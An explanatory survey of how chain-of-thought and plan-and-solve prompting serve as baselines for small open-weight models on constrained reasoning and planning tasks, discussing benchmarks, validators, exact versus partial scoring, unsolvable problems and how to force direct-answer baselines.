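# Chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve prompting as baselines for small open-weight models on constrained reasoning tasks

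## The four methods compared, and the models and tasks they are tried on

Chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve prompting both ask a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Each adds only a sentence or two to the prompt, so researchers usually use them as baselines when they train a small model to plan or reason. If the model does as well with one added sentence and without that training, the training has achieved little.

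### Small open-weight models

A language model is a program that estimates which text is likely to come next. It continues the text it receives, called the prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A prompt may contain a question alone, a question with instructions, or a question preceded by solved examples. Researchers call a prompt without examples zero-shot and one with a few examples few-shot.

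*A Survey on Large Language Models* (Matarazzo and Torlone, 2025) describes parameters as the internal variables a model learns during training. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, and it largely determines how much memory the model needs. According to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), a study of small models for physics teaching, each parameter takes one byte at 8-bit precision, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 gigabytes. Most phones have between 2 and 6 gigabytes of memory, which in practice limits them to models of roughly 4 billion parameters.

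The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team offers the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.8 billion parameters) for download and recommends the model for prototyping, fine-tuning and research. With a closed model, users send prompts to the developer's servers and get text back.

There is no agreed boundary between small and large models. According to *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026), published definitions either set an upper limit of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters or include any model that runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the hardware definition and adds that individual users can afford to fine-tune such models on a desktop graphics card. Below, "small" means up to about 10 billion parameters, and results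 from larger or closed models are labeled.

One reason to use small models is that they need little memory and computing time. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on relation extraction, the task of finding how the people and things in a text are connected. Its 360-million-parameter model fits in under 0.3 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and it handles one extraction in about 18 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card or 120 on an ordinary processor. A model on the user's own machine also works offline and sends no text to an outside company, although logging and poor disk security can still expose the text.

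Open-weight models are useful for research because they give researchers more control. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model, write the start of its reply, or cut the reply off after three words, and several comparisons in later sections depend on doing so. Small models are also easier to work with. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used models with 175 billion and 6 billion parameters and called the smaller one "significantly more convenient for research purposes".

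Small models are also better than their size suggests. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming graphics card, at under $2,500, could run models equal to the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. It also warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so these models may be further behind the best ones in real use. A small model's high benchmark score therefore deserves some suspicion, even before any prompting method or planner is added.

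### A puzzle with three rules

The running example is a small problem. Four talks, A, B, C and D, fill four slots at a conference. A comes before B. C comes immediately after B. D is neither first nor last. In what order do the talks run?

Four talks can fill four slots in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The rule that C comes immediately after B glues those two talks into a block, which leaves three things to arrange (A, D and the block BC) and so 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. A must come before B, and therefore before the block. That holds in half of the six:

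- A, D, B, C
- A, B, C, D
- D, A, B, C

The rule about D removes the order that ends with D and the order that begins with it. Only A, D, B, C remains.

Which rule a solver applies first affects the amount of work but not the answer. Starting with "A comes before B" leaves 12 orders to check against the other rules, while starting with the tightest rule leaves 6. Choosing which rule to apply first is a small planning decision, which a plan or a planner might improve. The alphabetical order A, B, C, D satisfies two of the three rules, so a solver who checks only those two will accept it by mistake.

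Problems of this type, whose answer must meet several stated conditions at once, are called constrained reasoning tasks. They suit experiments because a short program, called a validator, can check any proposed answer without a human judge and without evaluating the reasoning behind it. If p(X) is the slot of talk X, the validator for this puzzle tests whether p(A) < p(B), p(C) = p(B) + 1, and 1 < p(D) < 4.

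### Four ways to put the puzzle to a model

The simplest method is the direct answer, which some papers list as generative question answering. The model gets the question with no instruction to reason or plan. For the puzzle, the evaluator would state the three rules and add "Give only the final order." The model may write out its reasoning anyway, so *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) separates two baselines. In the requested baseline, the evaluator asks for the answer alone. In the forced baseline, the evaluator writes the opening of the reply and stops the model at most 16 tokens later. A forced reply to the puzzle might begin "The order is", and the limit leaves room for little more than the four letters.

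In zero-shot chain-of-thought, the evaluator gives the model no solved examples and adds a sentence such as "Let's think step by step", wording that Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) made standard in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Given the puzzle, the model might write that B and C must sit together, list the remaining orders, eliminate some and arrive at one. A second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer is", then extracts the final order from this text.

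Plan-and-solve prompting (Wang, Xu and colleagues, *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, 2023) replaces the sentence with a longer one that tells the model to devise a plan and then carry it out in the same reply. For the talk puzzle, a good plan would be to join B and C, list the possible orders, and test each against the other two rules. A more detailed version, PS+, adds reminders to extract the relevant variables with their numbers and to calculate intermediate results. Those reminders suit arithmetic word problems better than the talk puzzle, where the only variables are the slots and there is almost nothing to calculate.

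A learned planner is a model trained to do the planning. In *rSIM* (Chen, Li and Niu, 2025), a small language model acts as the planner and a second model, the reasoner, writes the solution. Before each step, the planner picks one of nine strategies, including decomposition, self-reflection, validation and termination, and inserts a matching instruction into the reasoner's text. On the puzzle, it might choose decomposition, so that the reasoner handles the B–C rule separately, then validation, so that the reasoner checks D's position, and then termination. *rSIM* uses both zero-shot chain-of-thought and PS+ as baselines, and most of the later sections are about this comparison.

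Training a planner or a reasoner means changing its parameters, usually through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of the wanted behavior. For example, researchers collect a few thousand ordering puzzles with worked solutions and adjust the parameters so that the model gives those solutions a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a rule or program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely, so no worked solutions are needed. For the talk puzzle, the validator could give a score of 1 to A, D, B, C and 0 to anything else.

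The scores can depend on more than a correct answer. In rSIM the planner's reward is the sum of three terms: one for accuracy, one that is +1 if the planner ends with the termination strategy and −1 if it does not, and a penalty equal to the share of its choices that went to the strategy it used most. Without the penalty, the planner could learn to repeat one strategy. The reasoner gets its own reward for a correct answer, the right format and following the planner's instructions. This joint setting trains both models. Chen and colleagues also test a "plug-in" setting, in which an already trained planner guides a reasoner that was not trained with it.

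Developers have already trained some recent small models to reason at length. According to the Qwen documentation, Qwen3.5-9B runs in thinking mode by default, so it writes out its reasoning before replying unless the user switches the mode off. An evaluator who forgets to do so and asks for a "direct" answer to the puzzle will get chain-of-thought anyway.

### What a baseline is for

A baseline is the result a new method has to beat, and it shows how well the model does without that method. The gain is the method's accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points, so it changes whenever the baseline changes, even if the method's accuracy stays the same.

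The choice of baseline can change how much a planner appears to help. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a closed 6-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family on grade-school mathematics. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write out a full solution before its answer, and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. A hypothetical planner that brought the same model to 25% would show a gain of 19.8 points over the answer-only version, but 4.4 points over the version that writes out solutions. A reader who saw only the larger figure would credit planning with an improvement that comes mostly from writing out the solution.

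The baseline can also make the gain look too small, if supposedly direct answers already contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues compare this to an A/B test in which the control group also gets the change. Their most striking case is a closed commercial model, run on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over when it was asked to answer directly, and by 16.0 points over when it was forced to. Both figures are correct, but interpreting either requires knowing which baseline was used.

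### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in this literature, and they differ in how closely they resemble the talk puzzle.

The two mathematical benchmarks resemble it least. GSM8K, released by Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps of simple arithmetic. MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, is much harder. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 of them. In both benchmarks a program compares only the final answer with a stored one, so a wrong argument that reaches the right answer is still marked correct.

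BIG-Bench Hard is a set of logic and language tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its creators started with 204 tasks and kept 23 on which no model of the time beat the average human rater. These contain 6,511 questions in total. In one of the 23, the model must order a few objects under logical constraints, which is the same kind of problem as the talk puzzle.

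*LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) contains 8,678 logic questions from China's civil service examination, each with four options. In one, a football coach must decide which of six players to field under four conditions, such as that exactly one of V and X must play. A solver has to chain the conditions, much as in ordering the talks, but a random guess is right one time in four, compared with one in 24 for the talks.

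Of the tasks, only Blocksworld tests planning in the strict sense, where the answer is a sequence of actions. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives the model a set of colored blocks, a starting arrangement, a goal such as "the orange block is on top of the red block", and four moves, which are pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. A validator checks that each proposed move is legal and that the last one reaches the goal. The validator is needed because a Blocksworld problem, unlike the talk puzzle, can have many correct answers. In one example from the paper, the stored solution takes four moves, while GPT-4, a large closed model, proposed six, two of which moved a block that it could have left alone. The validator accepted this plan, which a text comparison with the stored solution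 would have rejected.

### Two questions

The first step is to compare chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve prompting with direct answering and a learned planner, using the same small model, problems and scoring for all four. Ranking direct answering below the two prompts and the learned planner above them is an assumption. Written reasoning does not always help, and Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that the models they tested did worse on MATH when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered directly.

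Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt changes none of the model's parameters. If the model then solves ordering puzzles that it failed before, its weights must already have supported the ability, even though its ordinary answers did not show it. Researchers call this a latent capability. A gain from a trained planner and reasoner is harder to interpret because training does change the parameters. The training may have created an ability, or it may have taught the model to use one that a well-chosen prompt would have brought out without training.

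## Choosing constrained tasks and scoring the answers

The evaluator has to choose the problems and decide what counts as a correct answer before running any prompt. Either choice can hide a real gain or create a false one. If the problems are too hard, every method scores near zero, and a model that never solves anything can still earn points under a generous marking scheme.

### Task types and their validators

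Ordering puzzles such as the four talks are the simplest type. A logic-grid puzzle combines several orderings. For example, the solver might use clues to work out the owner, pet and drink for each of N houses in a row. *ZebraLogic* (2025), a benchmark of such puzzles, counts (N!)^M possible grids for N houses and M attributes. The talk puzzle has four slots and one attribute, so it has 4! = 24 possible grids, while a puzzle with four houses and three attributes has 24³ = 13,824. The clues allow only one grid, so the validator can compare the model's grid with the stored solution.

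Scheduling tasks add times and resources. In one example from *BANGLAPLAN*, a benchmark written in Bangla (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026), a student must print an exam card and reach the exam center before the gate closes at 8:45. The print shop opens at 8:00, printing takes 10 minutes, and the journey takes 25. A validator would check that she starts printing no earlier than 8:00, leaves at least 10 minutes later and arrives in time. She could start at 8:00 or 8:05, so more than one schedule would pass. To leave only one correct answer, Masud and colleagues state in each prompt what to optimize and how to break ties, and their program checks for an exact match. As a result, a schedule that meets every constraint but finishes later than necessary gets the same mark as an impossible one.

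For classical planning tasks such as Blocksworld, the evaluator describes the problem in PDDL, a formal language for specifying the objects, the starting state, the goal, and each action's preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects. A validator called VAL then executes the model's plan one action at a time, updating the state after each.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) includes a Blocksworld problem in which a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to reverse the red and blue blocks. The shortest plan has four moves: unstack red, put it down, pick up blue, stack blue on red. If the model leaves out putting red down, the plan validator VAL rejects the plan at "pick up blue" because the hand is full.

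A benchmark with a validator can still be flawed. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (2026) found that three of the five standard constraint benchmarks it examined have a shortcut that reaches the published score without a model. For graph coloring and N-queens (placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another), a two-line routine reproduces the expected answers. Evaluators should therefore run a few trivial strategies, such as always listing the talks alphabetically, and report the scores.

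### How an answer fails

A single accuracy figure mixes several kinds of failure. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave models planning tasks in ordinary language, checked every action against a hidden PDDL description, and put each failed attempt at a solvable task into one category. When the model has to return a complete plan, there are four:

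- Malformed output, which the program cannot read as an answer. "A, B, C" leaves out a talk, and a plan might name a block that does not exist.
- A broken rule. The order A, B, C, D puts D last, and the careless Blocksworld plan picks up a block with a full hand.
- An unmet goal. Every move is legal, but the plan stops too soon, for example after putting the red block on the table. Ordering puzzles have no separate goal, so this failure cannot occur in them.
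- A false claim that no solution exists.

These failures call for different remedies. Masud and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on correct answers and found that the training mainly reduced format errors and changed how often the model answered "infeasible". It raised the share of correct plans by only a few points. Someone who saw only total accuracy could have concluded that the model had learned to plan.

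Evaluators also disagree about how strictly to parse an answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues treat a plan that names a nonexistent object as malformed, while the LexiCon benchmark described below replaces an unrecognized action with the closest valid one. Either policy is defensible if evaluators apply it to every method they compare. Parsing the new planner's answers leniently and the baseline's strictly would give the planner a gain that comes only from parsing.

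The table gives Masud and colleagues' results for small open-weight models, in percent, with thinking mode off for the Qwen models. The benchmark has 744 solvable and 256 unsolvable problems.

| Model | All problems: correct | Solvable: correct plan | Solvable: wrong plan | Solvable: false "no solution" | Solvable: malformed | Unsolvable: recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.3 | 4.2 | 70.2 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.8 |
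| Qwen3.5-4B | 14.1 | 8.3 | 73.8 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.6 | 12.8 | 64.8 | 21.8 | 0.7 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.7 | 12.2 | 84.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 6.9 | 80.0 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Always "no solution" | 25.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Qwen3.5-9B scores twice as high overall as Gemma 2 9B, but the two models construct correct plans almost equally often. Nearly all of the difference comes from Qwen answering more often that no solution exists. It gains points this way on the unsolvable problems and loses few on the solvable ones where it gives that answer, because it would have got most of those wrong anyway.

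### Why the test needs unsolvable problems

If every problem in a test has a solution, a model can do fairly well by producing something plausible. Unsolvable problems test whether it checks the conditions. Replacing "D is neither first nor last" with "D is third" makes the talk puzzle unsolvable. B and C need adjacent slots, so they must take the first two, which leaves A last and breaks the rule that A comes before B. The new puzzle looks as reasonable as the old one, and a solver has to work through it to see that it has no solution.

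Masud and colleagues made their unsolvable problems by changing one quantity or rule until no plan worked. They preferred near misses, such as a request for 187 units when 186 are available. In the exam-card problem, the student cannot arrive before 8:35, so they moved the gate's closing time from 8:45 to 8:30.

Models often fail to recognize that a task has no solution. Ten of the 50 tasks in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study were unsolvable, and the models recognized this in fewer than 10% of attempts, although they almost never called a solvable task unsolvable. *TSLM* (2026) used the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Models trained in the usual ways deliberately rejected none of 100 unsolvable games, while a model trained to write out a whole search tree, including dead ends, rejected 97. The usual training contained no unsolvable examples,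 so those models may never have learned that they could reject a game.

A program that makes the opposite mistake and always answers "no solution" gets 25.6% on BanglaPlan, more than any of the five small models in the table. Unsolvable items can also decide a ranking. In *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open-weight model, produced the most valid plans, and its lead came largely from recognizing the problems that had no valid plan.

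Letting a model label problems as flawed can also lower its accuracy on solvable ones. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid and an impossible version. They retested four models from one provider, this time letting the models label a problem "flawed" and explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, and three solved fewer of the valid ones. The evaluator should therefore word this option the same way in every prompt and report accuracy on solvable and unsolvable problems separately.

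### Exact and partial scoring

Exact scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right, while partial scoring gives credit for each correct part. For logic-grid puzzles, *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) reports both puzzle accuracy (the share of grids with every cell correct) and cell accuracy (the share of individual cells that are correct).

On the talk puzzle, the order A, B, C, D meets two of the three conditions, so it gets 67% under partial scoring and zero under exact scoring. The exact score is the right one, since a conference cannot run in an order that breaks a rule. Guessing also earns substantial credit under partial scoring. A random order is completely right 1 time in 24, or about 4%. But it puts A before B half the time, C immediately after B a quarter of the time, and D in one of the middle slots half the time, so its average partial score is (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/2) / 3,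 or about 42%. Eight of the 24 orders meet exactly two conditions and so score 67%.

Partial credit can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model always answers A, B, C, D, while another solves puzzles like this one 40% of the time and otherwise guesses. The first gets 67% partial credit and the second 65%, but under exact scoring the first gets 0% and the second 42.5%.

Real models also rank differently depending on how their answers are scored. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked 15 models, all large or closed, to write short texts under up to 12 conditions, such as avoiding the letter "e" or using exactly three paragraphs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third when all conditions had to hold and eleventh by the share of conditions met. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of the individual conditions, compared with Gemini's 42.1%, but satisfied all of them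 at once only 12.4% of the time, compared with Gemini's 39.4%.

Exact scores fall quickly as conditions are added. In the simplest model of this, from *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a solver that meets each of m conditions independently with probability p meets all of them with probability p^m. At p = 0.9, that is 73% for three conditions and 35% for ten. Real results only roughly follow the formula. With eight conditions, Vasileva's models met about 41% of them on average and all eight 5.7% of the time, whereas the formula gives 0.41^8, or less than 0.1%. Part of the reason is that the average combines strong and weak models, and the strong ones produce most of the complete successes.

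Partial credit is still useful for diagnosis. If a small model never solves a puzzle, the partial score can show whether a prompt moves it toward a solution, as long as the evaluator also reports the score for guessing. Only the exact score can support a claim that a model solves constrained problems.

### Setting the difficulty

A test can show a gain only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. It is easy to choose problems that are too hard for small models. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) paired problems that have known efficient algorithms with related NP-complete problems, which have none known. Gemma 3 4B solved 16.4% of the easier problems and 7.3% of the harder ones, while Gemma 3 12B solved 43.5% and 26.4%. When accuracy is already as low as 7.3%, it can't fall much further, so a harmful prompt is hard to distinguish from one that has no effect.

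Measures of difficulty based on the problem help in building a test set, but they do not show how a particular model will do, so the evaluator has to test difficulty on the model itself. Masud and colleagues count the constraints and facts needed for a solution, and call a problem easy up to 10 and hard above 20. *ZebraLogic* uses the number of possible grids and the number of conflicts, or dead ends, that a solver program called Z3 meets. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) compared logic problems that differed 51-fold in difficulty for a conventional solver and found no consistent difference in accuracy across three language models.

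A short pilot may be enough, because accuracy tends to fall in a regular way as instances grow. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks: adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets nest properly, deciding whether a string of n digits has an even number of ones, and finding an item in a list of n. They used sizes from 2 to 500 and 100 random instances of each. The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with size:

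p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · exp(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate the curve implies at size zero, p∞ is the rate it approaches on very large instances, and ν sets how fast the curve falls. If p₀ is 1 and p∞ is 0, the success rate drops to 37% at n = ν. For addition, ν was about 26 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 67 for the 7-billion one and 363 for the 70-billion one. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. It also varies by task. For finding an item in a list, ν was 75 and 202 for the two smallest models.

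None of these tasks is a constraint puzzle, and the models wrote long reasoning before answering, so the values of ν do not carry over to the talk puzzle or to direct answers. The shape of the curve is still a reasonable first guess for the talk puzzle. For example, if a pilot finds 80% accuracy with four talks and 40% with eight, and accuracy halves with every four added talks, the evaluator can expect about 57% at six talks and 20% at twelve. The evaluator can check those sizes before generating the full set.

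On this curve, the gain from a better prompt also depends on instance size. With p₀ = 1 and p∞ = 0, a prompt that raises ν from 20 to 30 gains 6.8 points at size 5, 14.8 points at size 24 and 2.9 points at size 100. Testing only one size can therefore make the same method look strong or weak. Reporting results at three or four sizes avoids this. The evaluator should choose the sizes before testing the new method, just as Masud and colleagues fixed their difficulty thresholds before running any model.

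### Adding constraints

Adding rules is another way to make a task harder, and it brings standard planning problems closer to the talk puzzle. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra et al., 2025) presents a generator that does this automatically. It finds a shortest plan for a planning problem, then adds constraints that block that plan but leave the problem solvable. In one example, an agent in a grid of rooms can reach a red ball in 4 actions. With added constraints, including one that keeps a green door locked, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

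The models had to find a shortest plan. OpenAI's o3, a closed reasoning model, did so on 76% of Blocksworld problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. Each figure rests on 30 attempts, so the drop from 30% to 26% may be noise, but the overall decline is not. Models without built-in reasoning usually failed when there was more than one constraint. Because LexiCon selects constraints that lengthen the shortest plan, its scores do not separate the difficulty of tracking several rules from the difficulty of writing a longer plan.

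Huang and colleagues' benchmark, CoPE, adds one sentence to each problem, which can shorten the plan, lengthen it, or make the problem unsolvable. In the red and blue example, "You'd like to have all three blocks on the table" replaces the goal and shortens the plan from four moves to two. A rule that the yellow block must move immediately after the red one lengthens the plan to six moves, and a rule that no stack may exceed one block leaves no valid plan. The validator enforces these rules because the annotators rewrote the PDDL description for each problem. For instance, a ban on stacking block 1 on block 2 becomes a new precondition of the "stack" action.

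Adding a one-sentence constraint often halved the score. On 100 Blocksworld problems, Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash fell from 98% to 59% when it wrote plans directly, and the open-weight Qwen3-32B fell from 61% to 28%. On a simpler task, finding a coin in a house, Qwen3-32B fell from 96% to 52%. The smallest models in the study have 32 billion parameters, so it does not show how a model under 10 billion would respond. The older Qwen2.5-32B solved only 3% of the Blocksworld problems without the constraint, so its fall to 2% is almost no evidence of how constraints affect it. For a small model, it makes sense to find a problem size at which it solves most of the unconstrained problems and only then add constraints.

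### Renaming the objects

Blocksworld is decades old, and its problems and solutions are widely available online, so a model may have seen something close to a test problem during training. Generating new problems or changing the names helps guard against this. Huang and colleagues replaced the names of all objects, actions and relations in their Blocksworld set with labels such as "object1" and "action3", which leaves the logic intact. Without an added constraint, renaming lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 61% to 10% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 98% to 88%. With both the renaming and a constraint, they scored 4% and 25%.

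A drop like this may occur because the model memorized the familiar version, or because ordinary words like "stack" help it reason about new problems, as they help people. Small changes in form can also matter for no apparent reason. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, a surface change that kept the logic the same lowered the score of Llama 3.3, a larger model, from 100% to under 7% on one set of problems but barely affected Llama 4. For ordering puzzles, the evaluator should at least shuffle the labels, so that alphabetical order is correct no more often than any other order, and give every method the same renamed version of each puzzle.

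A model can recognize a planning domain even after it has been renamed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced names with random strings in eight domains and read the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model. The model often recognized four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. In the four it did not recognize, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the ordinary names, so recall does not explain most of its success.

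Corrêa and colleagues also show how much better the strongest models are than small ones. They generated 360 new tasks and checked every plan with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of three classical planners (programs that search for a plan), solved 234, running on one processor core for up to 30 minutes per task. Gemini still solved 231 when the tasks used random names. On the tasks with ordinary names, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

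These tasks are far too hard for a small-model test. They include Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. At PlanBench's scale, the evaluator can use a classical planner to find the shortest plan for each problem and show which problems have no plan.

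## Building the direct-answer baseline

The gain from a reasoning prompt is its accuracy minus direct-answer accuracy. Direct-answer accuracy is harder to measure because many recent models write out their reasoning even when instructed not to.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B on GSM8K with thinking mode off and the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." Qwen3-4B never gave a bare answer. It solved 90.0% of the problems, and 90.1% when told to think step by step. Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 93% of the problems and solved 44.4%, compared with 94.2% with step-by-step reasoning.

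Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B both depend on written reasoning. Subtracting the direct-answer score from the chain-of-thought score makes chain-of-thought seem to help only the larger model, which gains 49.8 points while the smaller gains 0.1. But when the researchers wrote the start of the reply themselves and scored only the first answer, Qwen3-4B solved 18.6% of a mixed set of GSM8K and MATH problems, and Qwen3-32B solved 33.6%.

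An evaluator can get a direct answer by asking for it, forcing it, showing the model solved examples that contain only answers, or giving the model a list of options and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them.

### Asking for the answer and forcing it

Ariel and colleagues (November 2026) give the fullest comparison of asking a model for a direct answer and forcing it to give one. Of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed between a prompting method and a direct answer, only four constrained the direct answer. The others asked for the final answer, showed answer-only examples or just posed the question, and did not limit how much the model wrote.

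Their own experiment used 29 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with up to 35 billion parameters. Thirteen have fewer than 10 billion. Each model answered every question with chain-of-thought, under the requested baseline and under the forced baseline. In the forced baseline, the reply began with an open answer box, and the model could add at most 16 tokens.

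The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished the other analyses. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Since small changes in prompt wording affect accuracy, they ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn templates and averaged the results.

Even when the prompt asked for the answer alone, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on an average of 43% of GSM8K questions, 43% of MATH-500 questions and 32% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. This share ranged from 0% to 100% across models on GSM8K, and it could also vary by task for the same small model. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded 16 tokens on 27% of GSM8K questions and 3% of BIG-Bench Hard questions, while Qwen3.5-9B did so on 4% and 34%. An evaluator therefore has to measure the share on the task at hand, because a figure from a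 mathematics benchmark may not hold for ordering puzzles.

A long reply does not always contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues had a language model check 2,525 of the requested answers for at least one step that the question did not already state. It found such a step in at most 1% of the short replies, and in 68% of the long ones on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long replies only added text, such as a restatement of the question. The share of long replies is therefore an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

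The long replies raised accuracy substantially. On the MATH-500 questions that drew them, the models were right 38.0% of the time when asked for a direct answer, 17.7% when forced to give one, and 46.9% with chain-of-thought. Asking for a direct answer therefore produced about 70% of chain-of-thought's improvement over forcing one (20.3 of 29.2 points). On questions that drew short replies, accuracy was similar whether the models were asked (24.3%) or forced (27.9%). The models also wrote long replies more often on harder questions, where reasoning matters most.

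The wording of the request also affects whether models answer directly. When the GSM8K prompt did not mention working, every model answered at length. A third of the replies were still long when the prompt said "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances." Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings tested, so the forced baseline is much easier to reproduce than one that relies on the prompt wording.

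To force a direct answer, the evaluator has to start the model's reply with the opening words of the answer. Lei and colleagues also tried putting "The answer is" and the opening of the answer box in the user's message, but Qwen3-4B still wrote extra text on every GSM8K problem and solved 91.0% of them.

Switching thinking mode off does not guarantee a direct answer either. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B with the mode off, and a language-model judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies. The paper's sample prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, so the result shows only that the switch does not prevent reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a workaround for models that always think. It inserted the marker that ends the thinking block into the reply of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open-weight model, added the opening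 of a formatted answer, and let the model generate one more token.

### What changes with the baseline

Ariel and colleagues determined which model in every pair gained more from chain-of-thought, first against the requested baseline and then against the forced one. The order changed for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the prompt template reversed the order of only 4% to 8% of pairs. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of them still changed order.

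The choice of baseline also affects general claims about which models benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022 that the gain from zero-shot chain-of-thought grows with model size. Ariel and colleagues tested this on eight series of models, where the models in each series came from the same developer and differed only in size.

| Result | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
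|---|---|---|
| Gain grows with size, MATH-500 | 7 of 8 series | 4 of 8 series |
| Gain grows with size, BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 series | 8 of 8 series |
| Gain grows with size, GSM8K | 4 of 8 series | 3 of 8 series |
| Increase in gain per extra point of baseline accuracy, MATH-500 | 0.03 points | 1.07 points |
| Effect of five answer-only examples, GSM8K | −5.7 points | +2.9 points |

The claim about size held in most series on MATH-500 under the requested baseline and in half of them under the forced one. On GSM8K, it held in half or fewer under either baseline. The fourth row compares models by accuracy instead of size. On MATH-500, more accurate models gained much more from chain-of-thought when measured against the forced baseline, but this advantage almost disappeared against the requested one. Another early claim, that chain-of-thought makes the smallest models worse, held in zero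 to three of the eight series, depending on the benchmark and baseline.

Gains from a built-in thinking mode depend on the baseline in the same way. Among eight models with such a mode, seven from Qwen, changing the baseline reversed the order of 11 of the 28 model pairs on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B, the only small model in the group, solved 25.9% of GSM8K problems when forced to answer directly, 94.0% with chain-of-thought and 91.9% in thinking mode. On MATH-500, the figures were 28.3%, 83.1% and 92.9%.

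The researchers left Qwen3.5-9B out of the same test because 83.4% of its replies in a pilot reached the 30,720-token limit. A small model in thinking mode can score badly just because it runs out of tokens, so the evaluator should report how often that happens.

### Correcting for long answers

The disagreement between the two baselines is partly predictable. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought, F forced accuracy, R requested accuracy, and w the share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced ones. Then, if C and F are about the same on both groups of questions,

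R = wC + (1 − w)F

and subtracting R from C gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

The gain over the requested baseline is therefore the forced gain multiplied by w, the share of short answers. Ariel and colleagues call this the corrected gain. Calculating w requires only the lengths of the replies, not an answer key.

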